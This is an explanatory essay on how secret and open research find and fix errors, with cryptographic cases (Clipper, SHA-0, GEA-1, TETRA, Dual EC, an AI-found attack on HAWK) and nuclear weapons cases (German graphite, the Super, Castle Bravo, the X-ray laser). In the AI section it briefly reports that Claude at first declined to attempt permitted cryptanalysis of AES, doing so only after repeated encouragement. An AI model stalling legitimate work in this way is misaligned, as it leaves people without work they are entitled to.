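| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Murphy, then Biham and Shamir, from 1990 | About 16 years |
| Practical identity-based encryption | Cocks, 1998 | Boneh and Franklin, 2001 | About 3 years |
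| Digital signatures | None known | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | None known |
| Linear cryptanalysis | None known | Matsui, 1993 | None known |

Identity-based encryption lets a sender use the recipient's name or address as the public key. Shamir proposed the idea openly in 1984, so the secret discovery in that row solved a problem an academic had posed. Cocks published his solution in 2001, the same year Dan Boneh and Matthew Franklin published theirs, which used a different method.

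Some of the lead times depend on what counts as a discovery. Williamson did not write up his second method until August 1976, and his lead is three months if counted from then. Ellis's lead was longer than the table shows, because he had a proof in 1970 that his idea could work, but Diffie and Hellman presented the idea in June 1976 without a proof.

The longest lead in the table is about fifteen years, on a single technique. That is about half the lead over academic cryptography that people outside the NSA sometimes estimate it has. All the leads of more than about three years began between 1970 and 1974, when it was easier to stay ahead because very few academics studied cryptography.

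The secret discoverers in the table all worked at GCHQ or IBM, not the NSA. In 1979 the NSA mathematician Robert Kibler worried that outsiders would erode the agency's technical advantage by discovering ideas known, "as we suppose", only to the agency. He evidently thought the agency had a lead but was less sure how large it was. Schneier noted in 1998 that nobody outside the agency knew whether it had invented public-key cryptography before hearing of it from the British.

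A more recent case suggests the gap has narrowed. In 2007 GCHQ's communications security arm designed Soliloquy, a public-key system meant to resist attack by quantum computers, which would break RSA. It relied on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many-dimensional space. The Register (2014) reports that between 2010 and 2013 three of the agency's researchers, Peter Campbell, Michael Groves and Dan Shepherd, developed a reasonably efficient quantum attack on the design. GCHQ abandoned Soliloquy and published an account of the failure.

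Academics had made a similar mistake. Peikert (2015), an expert on lattice cryptography, wrote that the attack worked equally well against two published academic proposals, one from 2010 and one from 2013. GCHQ's researchers deserve credit for finding a weakness that the designers of those systems had missed, and open researchers learned of it because GCHQ chose to tell them. But GCHQ had also spent between three and six years on a design with that weakness, while academics took four years to break the knapsack system. These are only two cases, and the attacks differ greatly in difficulty, but they don't suggest that the secret group was either decades ahead or hopelessly slow to correct itself.

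Agencies choose which of their secret discoveries to disclose, and this makes the whole record hard to interpret. Ellis wrote that cryptographers normally reveal their secrets only for the sake of historical accuracy, once it is clear that there is nothing more to gain from secrecy, but other motives play a part. Coppersmith wanted to dispel the rumour of a trap door in DES. GCHQ released Ellis's 1970 papers to accompany a speech on encryption by its director at MIT, and The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* suggests that the agency may have wanted to reaffirm its credentials. An agency can gain some prestige by announcing that it invented RSA first, but not by announcing that its staff spent ten years on a false theory.

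The resulting selection effect could be large. If an agency was ahead of academics on ten problems and behind them on another ten, but revealed five of its leads and only one of its lags, outsiders would conclude that it was nearly always ahead. Soliloquy is the one clear failure among the disclosures here, and even that disclosure let the agency present a clever attack.

The table is also distorted in the other direction, because it includes a discovery only after somebody outside has made it too. If GCHQ found a technique in 1980 that nobody else has found since, GCHQ's lead is more than 45 years, but no outsider can count it. The table may therefore leave out the longest leads as well as the worst mistakes, and nobody without a clearance can say which omission matters more. Secret designs that became public without their owners' consent are better evidence about the mistakes, because the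 owners couldn't choose to release only the flattering ones.

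## Secret ciphers that were later examined in public

Secret ciphers become public when their owners declassify them, somebody leaks them, or researchers extract them from a device. Outsiders can then check the closed review that the cipher had already passed. If they soon find a serious flaw, the reviewers may have missed it, or they may have known about it and approved the design anyway. Only a missed flaw is evidence against closed research as a way of finding errors.

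### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government announced an encryption standard for unclassified data, built around a tamper-resistant chip called Clipper. The NSA designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and kept it secret. The government wanted to give the public strong encryption without losing the ability to wiretap, so it planned to keep a copy of every chip's "unit key", split between two agencies. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) explains how this key escrow system worked and how a user could get around it.

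Each chip had to send a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field with its encrypted data. The field contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit key for the conversation (encrypted under the unit key) and a 16-bit checksum. The chip encrypted the whole field under a "family key" common to all the chips. Investigators with a warrant could decrypt the field, use the serial number to obtain the two halves of the unit key, and recover the conversation key. To stop users leaving the field out, the receiving chip did not decrypt anything until it had received a valid one.

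Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, realised that the receiving chip could check very little of the field. It did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not verify the encrypted conversation key and had to rely on the 16-bit checksum. A random 128-bit string has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing that checksum. A user could therefore try random strings on their own device until it accepted one, then send that string. The recipient's chip would accept it too, but investigators would find meaningless bits where the serial number and key should be.

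Each trial took 38 milliseconds on a prototype card, so the average of 65,536 trials took about 42 minutes. That is too long to wait before a telephone call, but it hardly matters for email or stored files, and 60 cards working in parallel would need less than 45 seconds. Blaze used only the card's standard interface, without breaking Skipjack or opening the chip. Ken Shirriff had independently suggested the weakness on an internet newsgroup that January. A longer checksum would have stopped the attack, but the field had no spare room, and enlarging it would probably have meant re-engineering much of the system. Frankel and Yung later reported further attacks on Clipper in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*.

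The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had issued the standard, replied in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (1994) that government researchers had already "recognized and accepted" that users could defeat the access feature if they took enough trouble. This is plausible, since the NSA would have known the odds of guessing a 16-bit checksum. But Blaze understood that the NSA now intended to add features to discourage the attack, so the agency was evidently more concerned about the weakness once it was public. Outsiders cannot determine whether the government knew beforehand, because they have no record of what the closed review found.

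The NSA deserves some credit for the discovery. It gave Blaze the prototype cards and technical data, and he thanked its staff for their openness in reviewing his results.

Skipjack itself did much better. Until the NSA declassified it in June 1998, the only outside reviewers were a small panel of civilian experts. Biham, Shamir and their colleague Alex Biryukov began publishing observations on it almost at once, and by 1999 they could break a version with 31 of its 32 rounds slightly faster than by trying every key. Nobody has published such an attack on the full cipher, so a closed group's design has withstood the best public attackers, though by only one round. Outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA calculated that margin exactly or was a little lucky.

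The NSA produced a sound cipher and a flawed escrow system for the same chip. It had been designing ciphers for decades, and many of its staff could check a new one. Escrow was a less familiar problem, in which the legitimate user was also the attacker. This suggests that closed review works best on the kinds of problem an organisation already knows well, though one chip is weak evidence.

### A flaw the NSA found first

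The NSA also designed the Secure Hash Algorithm, now called SHA-0, which NIST published as a standard in 1993. This hash function produces 160-bit fingerprints of messages. Nobody should be able to find a collision, meaning two messages with the same fingerprint, much faster than by brute force, which takes about 2⁸⁰ attempts.

In 1995 the government replaced SHA-0 with SHA-1, which adds a one-bit rotation to the step that expands the message. The NSA said this corrected a flaw but did not say what the flaw was. Three years later the French cryptographers Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published a way to find collisions in SHA-0 in about 2⁶¹ steps. Their method did not work on SHA-1, so the unexplained change had been a real improvement.

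This is the clearest known case of a secret group correcting its own mistake before outsiders noticed it. The success was only partial, because the flaw had passed whatever review came before publication. The repaired version, SHA-1, also had weaknesses. In his 2004 essay *The Legacy of DES*, Schneier reported newly published ones that he believed the NSA had not known about, and he guessed that the agency was by then only a couple of years ahead of public research. In 2005 Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu showed how to find SHA-1 collisions in about 2⁶⁹ steps, and in 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch research institute CWI produced one.

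Other designers of hash functions could see what the NSA had changed, but because the NSA did not explain why, they had to wait until 1998 to learn which mistake to avoid.

### Ciphers in telephones and police radios

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) also kept ciphers secret, showing them only to manufacturers who agreed to confidentiality. One of them, GEA-1, protected mobile data on GPRS networks in the late 1990s. In 2021 Christof Beierle, Gregor Leander and colleagues obtained the cipher from an anonymous source and published the first public analysis of it.

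GEA-1 has a 64-bit key, so trying every key would take 2⁶⁴ attempts. The cipher uses the key to fill three registers, A, B and C, which hold 31, 32 and 33 bits. It then XORs the outputs of the three registers to produce a keystream, a sequence of bits that it combines with the message. Registers A and C together could hold 2⁶⁴ combinations of bits, but the way GEA-1 fills them produces only 2⁴⁰.

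An attacker can use this to break the problem in two:

1. Compute the output of register B for each of its 2³² possible contents and store the results in a table, which takes 44.5 gigabytes.
2. For each of the 2⁴⁰ combinations of A and C, compute their joint output and XOR it with a known piece of keystream. What remains is the output that B must have produced.
3. Look that output up in the table. A match gives the contents of all three registers, and from these the attacker can work back to the key.

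The attack on GEA-1 needs only 65 bits of known keystream and takes about 17 million times less work than trying every key. Beierle and colleagues judged that registers with this property were very unlikely to arise by chance, and concluded that the designers had deliberately limited GEA-1 to 40 bits of security. ETSI had required the cipher to comply with export restrictions, which then often limited key lengths. The mobile industry's standards banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, but the researchers found that several later models still supported it.

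Police forces, armed forces and operators of power grids and railways use TETRA, a radio system that ETSI standardised in 1995. It had several secret ciphers for different markets. In 2023 three researchers at the Dutch company Midnight Blue, Carlo Meijer, Wouter Bokslag and Jos Wetzels, published the ciphers after extracting them from a Motorola radio. They found that TEA1, the version for commercial users and many export customers, compresses its 80-bit key to 32 bits before using it. A computer can try all 4.3 billion possibilities in about a minute. ETSI denied that this was a back door and said that export controls had determined the cipher's strength.

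In October 2023 ETSI's TETRA committee decided to publish all the ciphers, including newer ones meant to replace the originals. The decision did not cover the optional end-to-end encryption that some users add, which another industry group had designed and ETSI had recommended as extra protection. In 2025 Midnight Blue extracted one version of this encryption from a Sepura radio. It used AES, a strong public cipher, but reduced the 128-bit key to 56 bits before encrypting.

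The table compares the nominal key length of each secret design with the strength outsiders found. A strength of 40 bits means the best attack takes about as much work as trying 2⁴⁰ keys.

| Design | Public analysis | Nominal key | Strength found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipjack | 1998 | 80 bits | About 80 bits |
| GEA-1 | 2021 | 64 bits | 40 bits |
| GEA-2, its successor | 2021 | 64 bits | About 45 bits, with 1,600 bytes of known keystream |
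| TEA1 | 2023 | 80 bits | 32 bits |
| TEA2, for European police | 2023 | 80 bits | Midnight Blue found no weakness |
| End-to-end encryption in a Sepura radio | 2025 | 128 bits | 56 bits |

### Mistakes and deliberate weaknesses

The three largest shortfalls in the table, in GEA-1, TEA1 and the Sepura radio, all look deliberate. They therefore provide almost no evidence about whether closed reviewers overlook errors, since the people who approved the designs may have known exactly how weak they were. Counting them as failures of closed review would make secret groups look much less competent than they are.

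These ciphers show that secrecy can hide a known weakness from the people it endangers. Anyone who could read the TEA1 specification would have noticed that the cipher reduces its 80-bit key to 32 bits. Buyers couldn't read it, so they had no technical reason to object, and the weakness remained for many years after the export rules behind it had ended. This is close to what Kantrowitz meant by a cherished error, one that powerful people have reasons to keep.

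Midnight Blue also found a flaw in TETRA that looks like an honest mistake. The radios generate their keystream from the key and the network's time, which base stations broadcast without authentication. An attacker who has recorded an encrypted message can later imitate a base station and set a radio's clock back to the moment of the recording. The radio then generates the same keystream, which the attacker can use to read the message. The attack works whichever of the ciphers the radio uses, including the one for European police. No export rule required the flaw. As far as the public record shows, it remained through 28 years of closed review.

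Dual EC DRBG, a random-number generator, shows that publishing a design does not guarantee that anyone will act on its faults. Cryptographic systems need random numbers to make keys, and an attacker who can predict the numbers can often work out the keys. The NSA supplied the design, and NIST published it as one of four approved generators in 2006.

The generator uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on the curve by a number is easy, but undoing the multiplication is very hard. At each step, the generator derives a number *r* from its secret state, outputs most of one coordinate of *rQ*, and uses a coordinate of *rP* as its next state. If whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*, they can reconstruct *rQ* from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the 16 missing bits. Multiplying *rQ* by *d* then gives them *rP*,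 and with it the next state and all later output.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out at a conference in August 2007 and showed that 32 bytes of output were enough. They did not accuse anyone of knowing *d*, and nobody outside could have proved that anyone did. The standard let users generate their own points, but products had to use the original ones to receive official validation. RSA Security made Dual EC the default in one of its toolkits. NIST did not advise against using Dual EC until September 2013, after newspapers reported on leaked NSA documents. It removed the algorithm from its draft guidance in April 2014.

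Outsiders found the danger within about a year of publication, but NIST did not withdraw the generator until more than six years later, after a leak. Public criticism fixes a flaw only if someone has the authority and the will to act on it. The agency that had supplied the design was also NIST's most experienced adviser, so NIST had to weigh that agency's advice against a warning from two outsiders.

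### Designs that were public from the start

To judge the failures of secret ciphers, we need to know how often public ones fail. NIST has run two large competitions that provide a comparison. In 1997 it invited anyone to propose a successor to DES, to be called the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, 21 designs arrived, 15 met the requirements and five reached the final round in 1999. Rivals attacked one another's designs. Cryptographers broke MAGENTA, which Deutsche Telekom had developed in private, at the conference where the company presented it. The winner was Rijndael, a Belgian design, and more than 25 years later nobody has published a practical attack on it.

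NIST concludes that publishing DES was the best approach for security. It contrasts DES with a series of secret designs, in products such as mobile phones and DVD players, that outsiders exposed and broke after they were in wide use. However, many of these designs came from companies with little expertise in cryptography. A badly designed cipher would have been weak even if its designers had published it, though outsiders might have found the weakness before millions of people bought the product.

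NIST's second competition, for public-key systems that would withstand quantum computers, shows that public designs can still be weak, despite the success of AES. NIST accepted 69 designs in 2017, all of them public. By 2023, according to a count by the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, about half had turned out to fall short of the minimum security level, as had about a third of the 28 that NIST chose for the second round.

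Two of the failures came very late. Rainbow, a signature scheme first published in 2005, had reached the final round when Ward Beullens showed in February 2022 how to recover a key in about 53 hours on a laptop. SIKE relied on an idea from 2011, and NIST had just selected it for further study when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in July 2022 with a program that took about an hour on a single processor core.

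Castryck and Decru used a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997. The theorem and the design were both public throughout SIKE's life, but few people knew both subjects well enough to connect them, so open research can evidently have shared blind spots too. David Jao, one of SIKE's inventors, acknowledged afterwards that cryptographers have a poor understanding of a good deal of published mathematics.

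Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, note a similar limit in software, where published code becomes safer only if people study it and the developers fix what they find. Many people studied SIKE, but for eleven years none of them had the knowledge needed to break it. One reader with that knowledge may be worth more than thousands without it, and publication helps mainly by giving that person a chance to find the design. If the break had come five years later, SIKE might already have been in use. Through NIST's process, people could see the design fail, withdraw it and learn from the failure before anyone depended on it.

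### AI models as attackers

In 2026, AI began contributing to attacks in these competitions. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, by Straznickas and Weis, describes an attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that had survived two rounds of public review over two years. Both work at Anthropic, and they write that AI assisted most of the mathematical discoveries, while they mainly directed, organised and verified the work. The model was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the attack took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

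HAWK's secret key is a set of short vectors that generate a lattice. The public key gives the lengths of these vectors and the angles between them, but not their directions. To forge signatures, an attacker must find a set of vectors with the same lengths and angles. The usual attack searches for very short vectors in a lattice, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

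In 2025 van Gent and Pulles proved, in their paper *HAWK*, that the number of dimensions would at least halve if the attacker knew a hidden symmetry of the lattice. They did not show how to find one. The model found one with an operation that earlier attacks had overlooked. The HAWK scheme builds its numbers from powers of a complex number ζ. The new attack replaces ζ with −ζ, where earlier attacks used 1/ζ, and considers the matrix that relates the secret key to its altered version. The attacker does not know this matrix, but it satisfies equations that anyone can write down from the public key. The solutions form a second, smaller lattice, in which the matrix is one of the shortest vectors. Finding the matrix reveals the symmetry, and the method of van Gent and Pulles then recovers a working key.

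For HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions proposed for use, the number of operations needed for an attack fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to at most 2¹⁰⁸. For HAWK-1024, it fell from 2²⁸⁸ to at most 2¹⁸². Both attacks are still far from practical, but in a few hours on one server, Straznickas and Weis also recovered complete keys for HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had offered as a challenge. Anthropic told the designers about the attack in June, and the designers withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after publication, because larger keys would have made it too inefficient to compete.

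Public reviewers had already done much of the work needed for the attack on HAWK. Saarinen (2026) points out in *On AI & Cryptanalysis* that NIST had asked in May for more analysis of the assumption that failed, and that HAWK's own team knew most of the ingredients of the attack. Daan van Gent thinks in retrospect that only one modest step was missing (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026). Leo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and that a human reached similar results later the same week. The model could take the last step because other people had published the earlier ones. If HAWK had been a secret design, van Gent and Pulles could not have written their paper.

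AI also helped correct a mistaken attack. On 25 June, a group including Cong Ling, an academic cryptographer, conjectured that their method could break HAWK in polynomial time, which would have been much worse than what Anthropic found. They warned that they had not tested four of their assumptions. Saarinen spent two days implementing the method with AI models. It succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a toy version of size 8 and in none of 51 trials at size 16. One of the four assumptions was false, and Saarinen published the refutation ten days after the claim. Ling later concluded that humans make mistakes and are slower than AI.

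In September 2026, China published the candidates in its own competition for new cryptographic standards. In *NGCC Round 1*, Ivezic (2026) counted 104 public findings in the first three days. An AI-assisted sweep found bugs in the candidates' code on the first day, and other researchers broke five of the designs on the second.

If open research most often lacks skilled attackers, AI models may make public review much more effective. They could do the same for closed review, because an agency can run a model on a secret cipher and get criticism from outside the agency without giving anyone new a security clearance. But a model that has learned from the published literature can inherit its assumptions. When Anthropic first asked Claude to improve on the best attacks on AES, Claude declined to try, arguing that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied cipher. After repeated encouragement,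 it found an attack on a version with 7 of the 10 rounds. The attack was 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, though still completely impractical.

Checking the results has become the slow part. The model developed the AES attack in about a week, but two researchers took nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because anyone can run the program and see whether it recovers a key. *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* draws the same contrast and warns that models are even better at producing results that merely look real. When results can't be tested so simply, a closed organisation with few experts may have more discoveries than it can verify.

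Some AI cryptanalysis is already closed research. On 5 December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. Alspach (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk*, reports that the companies see no immediate threat to the public and that the new post-quantum standards are unaffected. The companies have restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where*, points out that they have not said which algorithms are weak, what an attack would cost or whether it would need a quantum computer. This caution gives users time to replace the affected systems, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the findings. If two companies made similar discoveries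 within months of each other, a third group could probably do so too, and the secrecy would then not be useful for long.

### Public ciphers for classified data

The NSA now relies heavily on public designs. In 2003 it approved AES, with keys of at least 192 bits, for top-secret information. Its current list of algorithms for classified networks also includes winners of the post-quantum competition. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that in December 2026 the agency urged the operators of those networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption.

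An agency that knows more about breaking ciphers than almost anyone would be unlikely to protect its country's secrets with algorithms it expected foreign governments to break. Its choice of publicly developed ciphers is therefore strong evidence that a public process can produce ciphers good enough for the most demanding user. It also suggests that, in most cases, keeping an algorithm secret adds too little protection to justify the trouble.

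The NSA's approval of public algorithms is weaker evidence that public review beats closed review. The NSA analysed these algorithms itself before approving them, so they have passed both kinds of review. It also has practical reasons to prefer public standards, which let it buy commercial equipment and communicate with allies and contractors. It still uses secret algorithms for some especially sensitive purposes.

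Algorithms that are still secret are the largest gap in the evidence, because no published record shows how good they are. The secret designs that outsiders have examined come mostly from commercial products, because anyone can buy a phone or a radio and take it apart. Those products were subject to export rules and tight budgets, which would have weakened them whether or not their designs were secret.

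Researchers also choose what to examine and what to report. Extracting a cipher from a chip can take months, so they tend to pick one they already suspect. A broken police radio makes the news, but few people outside the field have heard of TEA2, which was not broken. Skipjack is the most informative of the secret ciphers here because the NSA designed it to be strong and then published it in full, so outsiders had a fair chance to break it but could not.

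## Errors and corrections in secret nuclear weapons work

Nuclear weapons designers can check their work by setting off the device and measuring the explosion, and cipher designers have no equivalent test. But nuclear tests are rare and expensive, and a weapons programme has to make many decisions long before it has anything to test. Historians know a good deal about four errors that secret programmes made between the 1940s and the 1980s. For each error, we can ask what was wrong, who noticed, how long it took them, and whether open research would have found it sooner.

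### Boron in the graphite

In 1939 physicists in several countries realised that uranium might sustain a chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split more atoms. In natural uranium, the neutrons are much more likely to do so if a material called a moderator slows them first. The moderator must not absorb too many neutrons. The practical choices were heavy water, which was very scarce, and graphite, a form of carbon.

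In the spring of 1940, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, credits the work to them and Leo Szilard. Their figure was low, which favored graphite as a reactor material. Szilard, who had already held back his own paper on a graphite reactor, asked Fermi not to publish. Fermi resisted until George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia University, where they all worked, sided with Szilard. Other Americans went on publishing until June 1940, when a paper on the newly discovered element 93 alarmed British scientists. By the end of the year, open publication on fission had stopped. According to Conner's *Secrecy, Science, and the National Security State*, a review of the historian Alex Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy, the physicists expected the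 secrecy to be temporary and under their own control, but the government soon took control of it.

German physicists therefore had to measure carbon's neutron absorption themselves. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) reconstructs what happened from wartime reports that American investigators collected after the war. Physicists express an atom's chance of absorbing a neutron as an area, called its absorption cross section, which is about 3.2 millibarns for carbon and about 200,000 times larger for boron. Five boron atoms among a million carbon atoms are enough to double the absorption.

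In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg placed a neutron source inside a sphere of Siemens graphite and measured how far the neutrons spread. That distance, *L*, gives the absorption cross section:

σₐ = 1 / (3*N*²σₛ*L*²)

Here *N* is the number of atoms per unit volume, and σₛ is the scattering cross section, which measures how often neutrons bounce off carbon. Bothe got 9.2 millibarns for the graphite. To find out how much of this came from impurities, he burned some graphite and tested the ash, which accounted for only 1.7. That left 7.5 for carbon itself, more than twice the true value. A colleague had calculated that no chain reaction was possible above 7.8, and Bothe concluded that graphite was hardly usable.

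Bothe had made two mistakes. He took carbon's scattering cross-section, σₛ, to be 4 barns when it is about 4.9, which inflated his result by about a fifth. His graphite also contained about seven boron atoms per million. When he burned the graphite, much of the boron escaped as vapour, so the ash made the graphite look purer than it was. He had some excuse for missing the boron, because another laboratory had looked for it in this type of graphite and found none.

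Wilhelm Hanle, a physicist at Göttingen, detected the boron about three months later. But the German army distributed reports only to people it thought needed them, and Bothe apparently never learned of Hanle's result directly. Open research would probably have exposed the mistake immediately. Werner Heisenberg had predicted a value of 3 millibarns, and Fermi had measured 3.0 millibarns nine months before Bothe's experiment. If Fermi had published, Bothe would have had good reason to suspect his graphite.

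Heisenberg later blamed Bothe's measurement for Germany's decision to abandon graphite, and many historians accepted this. Park and colleagues doubt that the measurement mattered so much. Army reviewers in February 1942 knew about the boron and still rejected graphite, because they considered purer carbon practically impossible to produce. Germany had received no American petroleum coke, the best raw material, since January 1940, and it was short of coke even for making steel. In 1980 a former student of Bothe's calculated that a reactor made from Bothe's graphite could have worked, but Park and colleagues think it would have been impractically large.

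The Americans were not far ahead in their understanding. Fermi's value of 3.0 was close to the truth mostly by accident, and a repeat of the experiment in 1942 gave 4.9. Two weeks before Bothe did, Fermi had burned some graphite and found less than half the absorption he expected in the ash. Szilard guessed that boron had escaped, but the graphite company's physicist thought the loss would be small, the same reasoning that misled Bothe. The discovery of an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania changed the Americans' prospects.

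Both programmes also used the wrong scattering figure throughout 1941. It came from a measurement made at Columbia in 1935, before the work was secret. A measurement at Cambridge had given 4.8 barns, which is nearly right, but nobody had resolved the disagreement when secrecy began. In 1944 Bothe averaged the two figures, which brought him about halfway to the correct value.

Szilard pressed for secrecy in 1940 to keep useful results from Germany. He could not have known that Bothe would make a mistake the following January. Secrecy probably deprived the Germans of a correction, which benefited the Americans. The size of that benefit depends on whether Germany could have found enough pure graphite, and the evidence suggests it could not.

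### The first hydrogen bomb design

In 1941 Fermi suggested to the physicist Edward Teller that an atomic bomb might produce enough heat to make deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, fuse into helium. Teller spent much of the decade on a design called the Super, essentially a tube of deuterium with an atomic bomb at one end. According to *The first dozen years of the history of ITEP Theoretical Physics Laboratory* (2012), which describes a Soviet version known as the "Tube", if the burning fuel released energy faster than it lost energy through the sides, the reaction would travel along the tube and the bomb could be as powerful as its designers wished. Otherwise the reaction would die out.

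Tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, makes the fuel easier to ignite. In 1945 and 1946 Egon Bretscher measured its reaction with deuterium at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the atomic bomb. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) reports that the cross section was a hundred times that of deuterium alone. But tritium had to be made in reactors and was very scarce. In 1950 Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett, also at Los Alamos, calculated how the Super would behave with different amounts of it. They found that the Super would fizzle with any amount the United States could obtain, according to *John Ward* (2020), a memoir of a physicist who later worked on the British hydrogen bomb.

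A second error, deeper in the theory, was Fermi's conclusion that compressing the fuel would not help it ignite. In 1951 Ulam and Teller found a way to use compression, and on 1 November 1952 a device based on their idea exploded with the force of 10.4 million tons of TNT.

Teller's own laboratory colleagues therefore found the fault, about nine years after Fermi's suggestion. Much of that delay had nothing to do with secrecy. The atomic bomb took priority, many scientists left Los Alamos after the war, and Ulam and Everett's calculation was enormous for people working by hand. Openness would more likely have caught the error about compression. Anyone with the right training could have questioned that belief with pencil and paper, but few people were allowed to read it. When President Truman announced in January 1950 that the United States would develop a hydrogen bomb, the leading design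 was one that Ulam and Everett would soon show to be unworkable.

The Soviet Union was studying the same design at the same time, but because both programmes were secret, they couldn't correct each other. *The first dozen years of the history of ITEP Theoretical Physics Laboratory* suggests that the Soviet idea probably came from intelligence, although the detailed calculations were original. When those calculations resumed in 1949, one important coefficient was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 or even 2. The Soviet Union seems to have obtained the American design through espionage several years before anyone in America had shown what was wrong with it. Britain, an ally, learned nothing of the solution, because a 1946 US law forbade sharing nuclear information with other states.

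American scientists created some independence once they had a promising design. *John Archibald Wheeler* (2019) describes a group that the physicist John Wheeler set up at Princeton to work partly separately from Los Alamos, though the two groups communicated often. Its students and postdocs modelled the first test on a computer with less than three kilobytes of memory. A closed organisation can have more than one team work on a problem if it has the people and money, and if someone decides that a second opinion is worth the expense.

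### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a new hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, while Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5 to 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

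The bomb's fuel was lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the lighter of the two natural forms of lithium, the atom splits and produces tritium, which then fuses with deuterium. About 40% of the lithium in Bravo was lithium-6. The designers treated the rest, lithium-7, as inert. But fusion releases very fast neutrons that can split lithium-7 too, which also produces tritium and leaves a neutron to cause further reactions.

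The designers learned of their error from the explosion and understood it within about four months. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that by July Los Alamos had estimated lithium-7's cross section for producing tritium from fast neutrons at 325 ± 75 millibarns, compared with the modern value of 302.

Publishing the bomb's design would probably not have prevented the accident, because published research contained almost the same mistake. One of the first peer-reviewed papers on these reactions appeared on the day of the test. It estimated the cross section of one reaction that produces tritium from lithium-7 at 50 millibarns, roughly a seventh of the modern figure according to Bates and Chadwick. A physicist who knew that estimate might have told the designers that lithium-7 was not quite inert, but would not have led them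 to expect a yield of 15 megatons.

Missing data is only part of the explanation. Los Alamos based its July estimate mainly on existing measurements, so its scientists could perhaps have made a better estimate before the test if they had thought it necessary. Secrecy may have contributed indirectly, because nuclear physicists outside the laboratories did not know that a bomb's yield depended on lithium-7 and so had no special reason to measure it carefully. Scientists in a secret programme can read everything outsiders publish and still lack results from experiments that outsiders would have done if they had known what the programme needed.

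People in open fields also leave things out of their models. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth, uses Bravo as an example of incomplete modelling and asks whether the collider's public safety argument might be similarly flawed. On the available evidence, Bravo's error came from inadequate data and a lack of curiosity, and secrecy contributed at most a little.

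### The X-ray laser

The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory opened in California in 1952, partly to give Los Alamos a competitor. In the 1970s its physicists began designing an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb. The explosion would flood thin rods with X-rays, and each rod, just before vaporising, would fire a beam at an enemy missile. Hecht's *The History of the X-ray Laser* dates the first success to an underground test in November 1980. Teller and his protégé Lowell Wood promoted the weapon to the Reagan administration, and it became part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme Reagan announced in March 1983.

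On 22 December 1983, after another apparently successful test, Teller wrote to George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, that three measured quantities were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Roy Woodruff, who was in charge of nuclear design at Livermore, disagreed. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, describes a letter he drafted to Keyworth, in which he called the agreement only qualitative and pointed out that many questions in physics remained open. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, said he would prefer Woodruff not to send it, and Woodruff didn't.

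A year later Teller wrote to the chief arms negotiator, Paul Nitze, about a far brighter version called Super-Excalibur. He claimed that a single laser module "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down every land-based Soviet missile. Nobody had yet done a nuclear test of this version. Woodruff drafted another letter calling such a weapon "not impossible, but very unlikely", and Batzel again preferred that he not send it.

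Batzel thought that Keyworth, a physicist, would not misread the letter, because Keyworth knew Teller to be a "technical optimist". The draft to Nitze also discussed the money Livermore needed, and Batzel did not want to bypass the normal budget process by sending it. He suggested that Woodruff talk to Nitze instead, and the two met for about two hours. Woodruff also briefly met Keyworth. But he left Nitze no written objection to Teller's written claims, and he never managed to see the director of the CIA, whom Wood had briefed.

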